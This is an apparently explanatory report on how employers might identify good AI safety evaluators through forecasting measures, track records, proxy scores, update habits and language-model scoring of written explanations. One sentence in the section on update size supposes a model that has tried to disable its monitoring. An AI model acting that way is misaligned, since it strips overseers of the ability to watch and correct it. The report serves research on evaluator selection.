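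*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) suggests that people's abilities still predict how well they forecast with a language model. AI assistance could also narrow the gap between people, since a model can do much of the reasoning that these tests measure. In the study, 78 people took matrices and other tests, then forecast in teams of three. Only 14 of the 26 teams, or 42 people, had access to a language model, which is too few to show how much any one test matters.

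### The Coherence Forecasting Scale

Forecasts are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduces the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply these rules. Unlike the AOT scale, it has right answers. Some items test complementarity (the chances that something will and won't happen add up to 100%) and the relation between joint and single events (rain and wind together are no likelier than rain alone). Others test monotonicity, as in the bridge example, and stochastic dominance, where one gamble gives at least as good a chance as another of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts.

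A coherent forecaster can still be wrong, for instance by giving a 90% chance to an event that never happens. But an incoherent forecast always has a worse Brier score than some coherent forecast would, whatever the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to "yes" and 60% to "no". The Brier score, summed over both outcomes, is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 either way. Giving 50% to each would have scored 0.50, and lower scores are better.

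In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, one of them on a public forecasting platform, people who scored higher on the scale made more accurate forecasts. Scores on the scale explained more of the differences in accuracy than any other trait or demographic measure that Ho and colleagues collected. General ability probably accounts for some of this relationship. In a later sample of 170 people, the scale correlated at between 0.41 and 0.48 with tests of matrices, number series and denominator neglect, and with the Cognitive Reflection Test.

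Coherence matters for safety arguments built from several claims. Suppose a conclusion needs five claims to be true, and an evaluator gives each one a 90% chance. The evaluator can't coherently give the conclusion more than 90%, and if the claims are independent, the right figure is about 59%. The scale is meant to detect mistakes like assuming that five "very likely" claims make the conclusion "very likely". It doesn't measure whether 90% was a sensible figure for any of the claims.

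### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

The Good Judgment Project identified its superforecasters from seasons that lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, as Atanasov and Himmelstein describe. Few employers could run a selection process that long. In 2024, Mark Himmelstein, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others published a much shorter alternative in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. The test takes about an hour and consists of cognitive tasks and real forecasting questions.

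The cognitive tasks include most of those in the table above. The test's developers report that sensitivity to base rates (how common something is in general) and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after they controlled for traditional measures of intelligence.

The forecasting questions are about numbers that change over time. One asked for the value of the US dollar in Russian rubles on 31 May 2024. Another, an example from Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues' *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, asked for the 12-month change in US food prices. Test-takers give five numbers, called quantiles, rather than a probability. They choose the numbers so that they think the outcome has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below each one in turn. For the dollar, someone might answer 86, 89, 91, 94 and 100 rubles.

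Researchers score these answers with the S-score, which adds up penalties for the five numbers, so lower is better. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, meaning people can expect their best score by stating the range they believe. In the usual form of such a rule, the penalty for the 95% figure is 0.05 points for every ruble the outcome falls below it and 0.95 points for every ruble the outcome exceeds it. If the forecaster says 100, the penalty is 0.5 if the dollar closes at 90 and 9.5 if it closes at 110. Naming 200 to be safe would raise the penalty to 5.5 if the dollar closed at 90.

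Errors in rubles and percentages are on different scales, so researchers divide each error by the quantity's historical standard deviation. An error of 3 rubles would count as 1 if the exchange rate's standard deviation were 3 rubles.

The forecast format makes a large difference. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), the same people answered some questions with quantiles and others by spreading 100% probability over ranges of values, the usual method in tournaments. The study consisted of seven weekly surveys, five of which included forecasting questions.

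| | Quantiles | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (alpha) of a set of six questions | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.56 |
| Correlation between accuracy in the first and last surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Variance in first and last surveys explained by accuracy in the surveys between | 66% | 17% |

Simulations suggested that this was because almost everyone got a similar score under the probability format when a question turned out as expected. When it turned out unexpectedly, a few bad forecasters who had put extreme probabilities on unlikely values got perfect scores by luck. Zhu and colleagues recommend quantiles for identifying good forecasters.

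### What the 75% means

The developers report that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. In the Good Judgment Project, matrix reasoning had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy and so explained about 5% of the variance. In an earlier version, the whole test explained a little over 60%, and the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%.

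The lower figures match the team's other results. The researchers planned in advance to use accuracy in the first and last of the seven surveys as the outcome, and to predict it from the forecasts people made in the surveys between. This is how Zhu and colleagues got their 66%. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.67 between the cognitive tasks and accuracy in the same study, or about 45% of the variance.

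The 75% and 66% figures are probably not directly comparable. Accuracy in the first and last surveys correlated at only 0.58, so by standard testing theory the two combined have a reliability of about 0.73. No test could be expected to explain more than about 73% of the variance in the combined score. The higher figure most likely comes from a less noisy way of scoring accuracy, or from a correction that estimates what the test would explain if researchers could measure accuracy perfectly. Setti and colleagues developed one less noisy method, which estimates each person's ability from the typical size of their errors, allowing for each question's difficulty. An employer would see only raw accuracy, so the lower figures are the safer guide.

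All of these figures cover short periods. The forecasts used as predictors were made one to five weeks apart from those they were meant to predict, and some were made afterward, because the outcome included the first survey. The test has not been shown to predict how well someone will forecast a year later. The forecasting part also takes longer than an hour to score, because the questions have to be settled first. Those in the last survey were not settled for another month.

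The people in the study were also very different from tournament forecasters. The researchers recruited about 1,200 people online, aged 17 to 84, and almost two thirds were women. An earlier pilot recruited 170 people through Facebook. Tournament volunteers had degrees and an interest in world politics, but these samples probably included many people who had neither, as well as some who didn't follow the instructions. This wider range of people raises correlations, which is the opposite of the effect of range restriction.

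Some test-takers clearly misunderstood the format. Their five numbers should have risen from the 5% figure to the 95% figure, but some people gave them in reverse order, and others gave numbers that rose and then fell. Anyone who does this will score badly on forecasting and probably on the cognitive tasks too, which raises the correlation for reasons that have little to do with judgement. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since people who did well in the middle surveys nearly all did well in the others, while those who did badly had widely varying scores in the others.

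A question like "What will METR's estimate of the time horizon of the best public model be on 31 March?" would fit the test's format well, because it asks for a number that has past values and will be known on a set date. The test has no questions like judging a risk report whose evidence doesn't support its conclusion, or forecasting an event that has never happened.

### Poor forecasters and elite forecasters

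The cognitive tasks are better at identifying weak forecasters than at ranking strong ones. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tasks reveal more about people of below-average ability. Someone who prefers the bowl with 8 red balls among 100 has shown a weakness, but both good and excellent forecasters could answer correctly. Merkle and colleagues' scoring method also treats anyone who beats the original sample's highest score as having only equalled it.

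The results for superforecasters are consistent with this. Two thirds of them scored above the 75th percentile on the Forecasting Proficiency Test, compared with the quarter expected if the test were useless. An employer who interviewed only the top quarter would still have rejected one superforecaster in three. The developers also found that the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. This could mean that skill at this level is more common than the tournaments suggested, or that short-term questions about prices and exchange rates are too easy to show what makes superforecasters better.

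The test is therefore least informative about the people likely to apply for evaluator posts. It could still identify a candidate with impressive qualifications who handles probabilities badly.

### Adaptive testing

The full set of cognitive tasks in the pilot took about 103 minutes. Merkle and colleagues wanted to shorten this by giving each person only the tasks that would reveal the most about them. Exams such as the GRE, a US graduate school admission test, choose individual questions this way. If someone has answered many easy questions correctly, the examiner learns little by asking another. Merkle and colleagues applied the idea to whole tasks, so a person's score on one task determines which comes next.

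They first needed a large group of people to take every task. From the results, a statistical model estimated how difficult each task was and how sharply it separated people at each level of ability. After that, the procedure is simple:

1. Everyone starts with the task that reveals the most about an average person.
2. The computer estimates the person's ability from all the tasks completed so far.
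3. It chooses the remaining task that reveals the most about someone at that level, or the most per minute.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the tasks or the time run out.

Merkle and colleagues tried this on 146 people from the pilot who had already completed all the tasks, entering their scores into the computer one at a time. The first task, denominator neglect, takes only two or three minutes, and its scores alone correlated with forecasting accuracy at more than 0.5. The correlation rose to about 0.60 and then 0.67 as more scores were added, but it levelled off after about an hour of testing, which makes the final 30 minutes unnecessary.

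The order of tasks was similar for almost everyone, so most of the time saved came from choosing quick, informative tasks rather than from tailoring them to each person. Merkle and colleagues had already got similar results in the pilot with fixed sets of tasks.

| Tasks in the pilot | Time | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection, two versions of denominator neglect, Berlin Numeracy, vocabulary and number series | 17 minutes | 0.61 |
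| The same, plus matrix reasoning and a test of abstract patterns | 38 minutes | 0.67 |
| All tasks | 103 minutes | 0.70 |

At a correlation of 0.61, the person with the higher score is the better forecaster in about 71 of 100 random pairs, and at 0.70 in about 75. An employer might reasonably decide to use the extra 86 minutes for something else. The 17-minute set would probably do slightly worse with new people, because the researchers chose its tasks using the same 170 participants. However, the tasks were about as informative in the larger study, and scores calculated from the pilot's estimates correlated at 0.99 with scores calculated afresh.

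Faster testing can also leave out useful tasks. The model assumes that a single ability lies behind all the tasks, which Merkle and colleagues admit is certainly wrong, and it rates each task by how much it reveals about that ability. One of the tasks it rated as uninformative measured calibration on general knowledge questions. This doesn't show that calibration is unimportant for forecasters or evaluators, because a task that measures something separate from reasoning ability will get a low rating even if it would improve hiring decisions.

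## Track records and quick substitutes

An employer with enough time can measure forecasting skill directly, rather than infer it from a reasoning test, by asking candidates to forecast real events and scoring them once the outcomes are known. Accuracy on past questions predicts accuracy on new ones better than any trait or test does. But a track record takes months to build, so researchers have also looked for signs of skill that appear sooner.

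### How well past accuracy predicts future accuracy

Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who worked alone. They split each person's questions randomly in half and found that accuracy on the two halves correlated at 0.74. At that correlation, in about 77 of 100 random pairs of forecasters, the one who did better on one half also did better on the other. In the same sample, a combined score from four reasoning tests correlated with accuracy at 0.27.

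Random halves come from the same period, so comparing them makes skill look steadier than it is over several years. Forecasters' leaderboard ranks correlated at only 0.37 between seasons two and three and 0.44 between seasons three and four. At a correlation of 0.4, the better of two forecasters this year will also be the better one next year about 63% of the time. Earnings in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, were less consistent, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.18 between seasons.

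The Hybrid Forecasting researchers measured how quickly a forecaster's track record becomes a better predictor of accuracy than other information. Before any outcomes were available, test scores, questionnaires and personal details such as education explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in 2018 and 11% in 2019. The researchers then added each person's results on the first 10 or 20 questions to close, and on progressively more after that, to predict accuracy on later questions. Past performance outweighed all the trait measures once 20 questions had closed. A model that used all of this information explained 57% of the differences after 80 questions in 2018 and 53% after 200 questions in 2019.

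This doesn't mean that 20 scored answers per person are enough. The 2018 volunteers skipped most questions, so many had answered few of the first 20. "Past performance" also included how many forecasts people had made. In 2018, the number of forecasts was more informative than accuracy until about 40 questions had closed, probably because volunteers who kept coming back also took more care. In 2019, when everyone had to make a minimum number of forecasts to get paid, accuracy was more informative from the start.

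Evaluators will often have to judge longer-term or less familiar questions than the ones in their record. In Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which Atanasov and Himmelstein summarise, their calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with their calibration on long-term ones. The correlation for discrimination was 0.44. Between questions inside and outside their specialty, the correlations were 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. Skill therefore carries over in part, at least among political questions that eventually have an answer.

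### How many questions a fair record needs

A short record is mostly luck. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, estimates how reliability changes with the length of a test:

R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the existing test, R is the reliability of the new one, and k is the new test's length divided by the existing test's length. An earlier analysis of the same 515 forecasters found a correlation of 0.75 between halves that averaged 21.5 questions each, which gives r. For a record of 10 questions, k is 10 ÷ 21.5, or about 0.47, and R is 0.58. For 100 questions, k is about 4.65 and R is 0.93.

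The formula assumes that the added questions measure the same skill as the old ones, and measure it equally well. It also assumes that skill stays constant and that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on another. Questions about AI can easily break the last assumption. If ten questions all depend on whether one company releases a model by June, a candidate who guesses correctly will do well on all ten, and the record contains little more information than a single question would.

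In the 2019 Hybrid Forecasting season, researchers compared paid workers' accuracy on the first half of the questions to close with their accuracy on the second half, and found a correlation of 0.54. The workers had answered about 27 questions in each half. The Good Judgment figures would have implied a correlation of about 0.79. The table applies the formula to both results.

| Questions answered | Reliability, from Good Judgment Project | Reliability, from Hybrid Forecasting 2019 |
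|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The gap may reflect the different recruits and questions, or the months between the two halves. An employer who wants a reliability of 0.8 should therefore plan for between 30 and 100 questions. Ten questions are enough to identify someone badly confused about probability, but not to rank two good candidates.

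Candidates should also answer the same questions, because someone who picks easy ones will get a better Brier score without being a better forecaster. Where this is impossible, researchers measure how far each score is from the average on the same question, in standard deviations, and then average these differences across questions. If the average score on a question is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20, a forecaster who scores 0.10 is one standard deviation better than average.

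### Late starters and late errors

Tournament questions stay open for months, and forecasting usually gets easier as news comes in. The plain Brier score averages a person's daily errors from the day of their first forecast, so people can improve their scores just by waiting. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, propose a score that corrects for this, the linear time-weighted Brier score:

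Time-weighted score = (1 × B₁ + 2 × B₂ + … + T × B_T) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + T)

B₁ is the Brier score of the forecast on day 1, and T is the last day. Later errors therefore count more. A day without a forecast gets the score of an evenly spread forecast, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The weighted score is strictly proper, like the plain Brier score.

Suppose a question stays open for ten days and the event happens. The table shows three scores for each of four forecasters. The middle score penalizes missing days but weights every day equally.

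| Forecaster | Plain Brier | Charge for missing days, equal weights | Time-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten days | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| No forecast for five days, then 90% | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 30% for five days, then 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 90% for five days, then 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Schuler and colleagues argue that the third forecaster is better than the fourth. If a question gets easier, a skilled forecaster should be at least as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so someone who starts right and ends wrong was probably lucky at first.

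They first compared the scores in a simulation in which they knew each forecaster's true skill, and the time-weighted score tracked that skill better than the plain Brier score did. They then used real data from all four years of the Good Judgment Project, which included 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions, and looked for links between each type of score and 29 other variables.

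Thinking styles and personality had very small links with accuracy or none on every score, and the significant links were no larger than 0.06 on a scale similar to a correlation. People who changed their forecasts in larger steps were less accurate (0.24 to 0.28). Probability training and teamwork were linked to slightly better plain Brier scores, but not to better results on any score that accounted for timing. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team meetings take time, so people in these groups may have forecast later. If so, they may have started with more information, which could explain part of the benefit under the plain score. Placing superforecasters in teams together had by far the strongest link with accuracy, at 0.85 on the time-weighted score.

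The evidence supports penalizing missing days much more strongly than it supports weighting late errors more heavily. On the real data, the time-weighted score and the equally weighted score with the same penalty agreed almost perfectly (0.99), so the weighting changed very little. The time-weighted score's advantage in the simulation also depended on assuming that skilled forecasters start sooner. When Schuler and colleagues removed the links between skill and the other traits of their simulated forecasters, including delay, the time-weighted score was no better than the plain one.

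Their main empirical argument for the weighting is that it separates superforecasters from everyone else most clearly, by 0.07 more than the equally weighted score does. But the organisers chose superforecasters from a leaderboard that filled in missing days with the group's median score. A score that favours people who start early and keep their forecasts current would likely favour this group, whether or not it measures foresight better.

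One objection to counting a late error ten times as much as an early one is that early accuracy is worth more, because people act on early forecasts. An evaluator who advises on releasing a model, for example, has to be right before the release. Schuler and colleagues reply that early accuracy leads consistently to good decisions only when it comes from skill, and that lucky early forecasts will be followed by unlucky ones. This is true, but averaging over many questions already removes most of the luck, so their reply doesn't justify the heavier weight on late errors.

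Atanasov and Himmelstein, however, found that people's last forecasts on each question were a more reliable measure than their first ones, with reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.68. They suggest that last forecasts partly show who makes the effort to keep updating, which is useful to know about an employee. An employer who wants to measure judgement alone can remove the effect of updating by having every candidate answer the same questions on the same day.

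### Five families of predictors

Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 ways of identifying good forecasters, sorted them into five families, and tested many of them on the 515 Good Judgment forecasters. The table shows correlations with accuracy, where positive values mean better accuracy. For measures that come from the forecasts themselves, the researchers calculated the measure on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other.

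| Family | When an employer can use it | Measures and their correlations with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | After outcomes arrive | Brier score 0.74; discrimination 0.57; calibration 0.36 |
| Closeness to other people's forecasts | Once several people have forecast | Proxy score, all forecasts 0.60; proxy score, first forecasts 0.52 |
| Behaviour while forecasting | During the forecasting period | Smaller updates 0.45; more frequent updates 0.32; bolder first forecasts 0.15 |
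| Traits | Before any forecasts | Reasoning tests 0.27; actively open-minded thinking 0.10; conscientiousness −0.13 |
| Expertise | Before any forecasts | Political knowledge quiz 0.10; advanced degree −0.01; self-rated expertise 0.00 |

Discrimination predicted accuracy much better than calibration did. Atanasov and Himmelstein explain that most of these forecasters were already fairly well calibrated, so the best ones stood out by telling likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration may explain more of the differences in accuracy among evaluators who have never had their probabilities scored, but poor calibration is also easier to correct than poor discrimination. Omar's case is an example, since the answer was always no when he said 70%.

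The last row gives reason for caution about choosing people by their credentials. Forecasters who rated themselves as experts on a question were no more accurate than those who didn't. In a separate study of clinical trials, doctors who had worked on a trial predicted its results no better than outside observers. Tetlock found that experts whom the media and governments consulted more often tended to be more overconfident (r = 0.33).

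### Proxy scores

A proxy score measures how close a forecast is to the group's average forecast, so an employer can calculate it before knowing the outcome. Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed the method in 2017. The proxy score for a yes-or-no question is 2 × (p − c)², where p is the person's forecast and c is the group's average, and lower scores are better.

The method works if the group's forecast is about right. Suppose c is the true chance of the event. The forecaster's expected Brier score is then

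2 × (p − c)² + 2 × c × (1 − c)

The second part is the same for everyone who answers the question, so the person with the best proxy score also has the best expected Brier score. If c is 20%, someone who says 25% has a proxy score of 0.005 and an expected Brier score of 0.325, while someone who says 70% has a proxy score of 0.5 and an expected Brier score of 0.82. Luck also affects proxy scores less, because they don't depend on whether a 20% event happened.

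In the Good Judgment data, proxy scores on one half of the questions correlated at 0.60 with accuracy on the other half. Scores based only on people's first forecasts, which are available within days, correlated at 0.52. When Witkowski and colleagues compared pairs of forecasters, the one with the better proxy score after 30 questions was more accurate on new questions about 65% of the time. In a later study by Himmelstein and others, with 175 people and 11 events, proxy scores correlated at 0.44 with accuracy on different questions, and were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones.

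A proxy score penalises anyone who is right when the group is wrong. Suppose the group gives an event a 20% chance, one candidate says 70%, another says 25%, and the event happens. The first candidate has the better Brier score, 0.18 against 1.125, but the worse proxy score, 0.5 against 0.005.

This could happen often in AI safety, where whole groups have been badly wrong. Anyone who had correctly predicted how few novices would succeed in the laboratory trial described earlier, or how soon AI would match a team of virologists, would have received a poor proxy score.

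Atanasov and Himmelstein still expect closeness to the group's forecasts to be the most valuable kind of measure in a tournament on existential risk, because many of its questions would take decades to settle. But until those questions are settled, nobody can check whether the group is right. Its members may share a bias, and an employer who compares candidates with a group of worried safety researchers would choose different people from one who uses a group of sceptics. An employer could build the group from people with good track records, which Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest but did not test.

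Proxy scores also depend on candidates forecasting independently. The Good Judgment forecasters were trying to be accurate, and the leaderboard ranked them on accuracy. Candidates who knew they would be hired for being close to the group would do better to guess what everyone else would say. If they could copy a public forecast, their scores wouldn't measure their judgement.

Two other measures can partly make up for the bias towards conformity. One is boldness, or how far a forecast is from an even split. Atanasov and Himmelstein used a statistical method that drops predictors that add too little, and gave it no information about outcomes. Proxy scores on first forecasts were the strongest predictor, followed by boldness. If the group's forecast is 80%, forecasts of 70% and 90% get equal proxy scores, but people who tended to give the bolder answer were more accurate. This may be because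 the group's average was too cautious, and a different way of averaging could remove the effect.

The contribution score, which David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed, measures how much better or worse a group's forecast gets when one person is removed. If 19 people rely on the same news reports and the twentieth knows something different, removing the twentieth worsens the forecast more than removing any of the others. The score credits people who are right when they disagree with the group, but it can't replace a proxy score at the start because it requires known outcomes.

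### Small and frequent updates

The way people revise their forecasts also gives some indication of their skill before a question closes. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) distinguished three habits: how often people change a forecast, how large the changes are, and how often they re-enter the same number to confirm it. People who made smaller changes were more accurate (r = 0.45), as were those who made more frequent changes (r = 0.32). Confirming a forecast had almost no link with accuracy on its own.

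How often a person updates is very stable across questions. The number of updates per question on one half of a person's questions correlated at 0.98 with the number on the other half. An employer could therefore measure it quickly, although it partly reflects effort. It should be less informative when the job requires everyone to update on a schedule.

Schuler and colleagues point out that people who start with a good forecast don't need to move it far, which could explain the link between accuracy and small changes. If an event happens, someone who first gave it an 80% chance has 20 points left to move, while someone who started at 20% has 80. Small steps may therefore be as much a result of accuracy as a cause of it. They are still useful for predicting who will be accurate, but telling a candidate to take smaller steps might not make them more accurate.

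Researchers write in Scientific American that they randomly assigned about half of their forecasters to an hour of training. The trained forecasters then updated in smaller, more frequent steps and were more accurate than the untrained group. This is some evidence that habits and accuracy can improve together, but it doesn't show that the smaller steps caused the gain in accuracy, since the training could have improved both separately.

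Update size is also easy to fake. A candidate who knows that employers like small steps can move from 30% to 60% in six equal steps instead of all at once. And small steps are sometimes a mistake, because an evaluator who learns that a model has tried to disable its monitoring should change their mind a lot, and immediately.

### Scoring written explanations

Evaluators usually have to explain their conclusions in writing, so an employer may have explanations to judge long before outcomes are known. Earlier research found modest links between what forecasters wrote and how accurate they were. In two samples, forecasters who compared an event with similar past cases tended to be more accurate (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32), while those who wrote more about the future tended to be less accurate.

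Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used language models to look for 60 patterns of reasoning in 55,463 explanations that accompanied forecasts in the Good Judgment Project. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each explanation on every pattern from 0 (no sign of it) to 2 (clear evidence). The researchers then combined the ratings into one score, using the weights that best predicted forecast accuracy. Scoring all the explanations cost about $400.

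The score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and, when averaged over at least ten explanations by the same person, at 0.51 with that person's accuracy. The corresponding correlations for older methods, such as counting types of words, were 0.06 and 0.39. Accuracy tended to be higher when explanations matched their forecasts and forecasters paid attention to timing. It tended to be lower when forecasters oversimplified, were extremely confident or ignored comparable cases.

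To see how this compares with other information, Karvetski and colleagues followed 990 forecasters from one season to the next.

| Measure | Correlation with a forecaster's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 |
| Size of updates | 0.57 |
| Explanation score | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.52 |
| Length of explanations | 0.30 |

The 0.70 for past accuracy is much higher than the correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between leaderboard places. One likely reason is that this study multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered. People who are active one year tend to be active the next, so the 0.70 partly measures persistence.

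The explanation score was better at finding weak forecasters than at ranking good ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts by explanation score into nine equal groups, accuracy rose sharply from the worst group to the third-worst and barely rose after that. Sorting forecasters by score showed a similar pattern, although accuracy kept improving somewhat in the higher groups. An employer could use the score to decide which candidates to look at more closely, but not to choose between finalists.

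In the tournament's last season, forecasters used a checklist from their training to rate the usefulness of other people's explanations. Across 5,190 explanations, the average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with 0.23 for the language model's score. Raters strongly preferred long explanations (r = 0.62), but length had almost no link with accuracy. They also gave little weight to extreme confidence, one of the clearest signs of a bad forecast. Pairs of raters who judged the same explanations agreed only modestly (average r = 0.33).

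The gap was smaller when the researchers averaged over several explanations per person. Among 141 forecasters, the correlations with accuracy were 0.50 for the model's score and 0.40 for human ratings, a difference that could be due to chance. In a newer study with different questions, human readers were slightly better than the model at judging single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) and worse at judging forecasters (0.33 against 0.46). That study is also the best evidence that the method generalises, because Karvetski and colleagues applied the old formula, without refitting it, to 42,809 explanations about events in 2025. These events happened after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered the outcomes.

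None of these explanations came from people competing for a job. The tournament forecasters wrote theirs between 2011 and 2015, before language models could help, and nobody had told them about the 60 patterns. A candidate today could ask a model to add comparable cases, remove signs of overconfidence and make the text match the forecast, without improving the forecast. An employer who wants to score explanations should have candidates write them under supervision.

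## Work samples built from AI safety evidence

A work sample is a test in which a candidate does part of the job. For an evaluator, this means reading evidence about an AI system, judging how far it supports a claim, and explaining why. Results so far give little reason to assume that people who forecast elections and oil prices well are also the best judges of AI, so forecasting skill may not be a good substitute for a work sample.

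### Does forecasting skill carry over to AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and domain experts, who specialised in subjects such as AI or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about tests on which AI systems improved quickly. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

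| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these forecasts were scored as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score would be about 1.64 and the domain experts' about 1.17. Both are far worse than the 0.5 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

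The domain experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts also expected more progress in climate technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Similarly, in the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues asked about, superforecasters predicted a 16% success rate for novices with language models and virologists predicted 40%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. These groups of forecasters were small, so the gap between them could be due to chance.

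In all three cases the superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did. This helped them on hydrogen and laboratory skills and hurt them on AI test scores, so their accuracy depended partly on how fast each subject was changing. A test that used only the four AI questions would favour candidates who expect rapid progress, and one that used only the laboratory trial would favour sceptics.

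General skill or knowledge still helped in the tournament. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants, including the superforecasters, did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

Short-term accuracy also did not show whose long-term views to trust, because its correlations with participants' estimates of various catastrophic risks were all close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two sides spent four months exchanging arguments, with incentives to share their best ones, and neither materially changed the other's mind.

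People who follow AI closely have done better on short-term questions about test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best score in 2025 was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they expected 62% and the best score was 82%. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Forecasters could extrapolate benchmark scores from past results, but the risk rating depended on OpenAI's judgement about how much its models would help people without expertise, which is closer to what evaluators have to assess.

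### The METR trial

METR's trial of AI coding tools shows that specialists can mispredict a study's result by a wide margin even when they know its design. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task.

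The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, after describing the study's design, the projects and the programmers' experience with AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the economists had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and the machine-learning experts by 38%. The programmers had predicted a 24% cut, and after finishing they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

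The programmers were wrong about whether AI helped, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. An employer who tested only one of these skills could easily misjudge a candidate's ability at the other.

The payment scheme gave the outside experts little reason to be careful. For most, the reward was $50 × (1 − error²), with a minimum of zero. Someone who predicted that a task would take 0.7 times as long when it took 1.2 times as long, an error of 0.5, would still have earned $37.50. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the minimum, the rule did not always reward people most for reporting what they believed.

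METR's later results complicate the use of this trial as a test question. In a second experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that programmers from the original trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger, but regards these results as very weak evidence of its size. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed were holding back tasks for the same reason.

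People's own estimates are a poor substitute. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

By late 2026, some specialists were making the opposite mistake. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.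 METR's estimate measures model progress on well-defined tasks, not how quickly individual programmers work, so both findings can be right.

These results suggest that test questions should ask what a particular study measured ("Did tasks take less time with AI in this trial?"), because the answer to a general question ("Does AI make programmers faster?") may change within a year. They also suggest that the test should include some results that surprised optimists and some that surprised sceptics.

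### How far experts agree

Some questions in a work sample have a measured answer. Others, such as how well a report supports its conclusion, need an expert to mark them, and experts who read the same evidence often disagree.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. All three used the same instructions and a shared rubric covering eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm.

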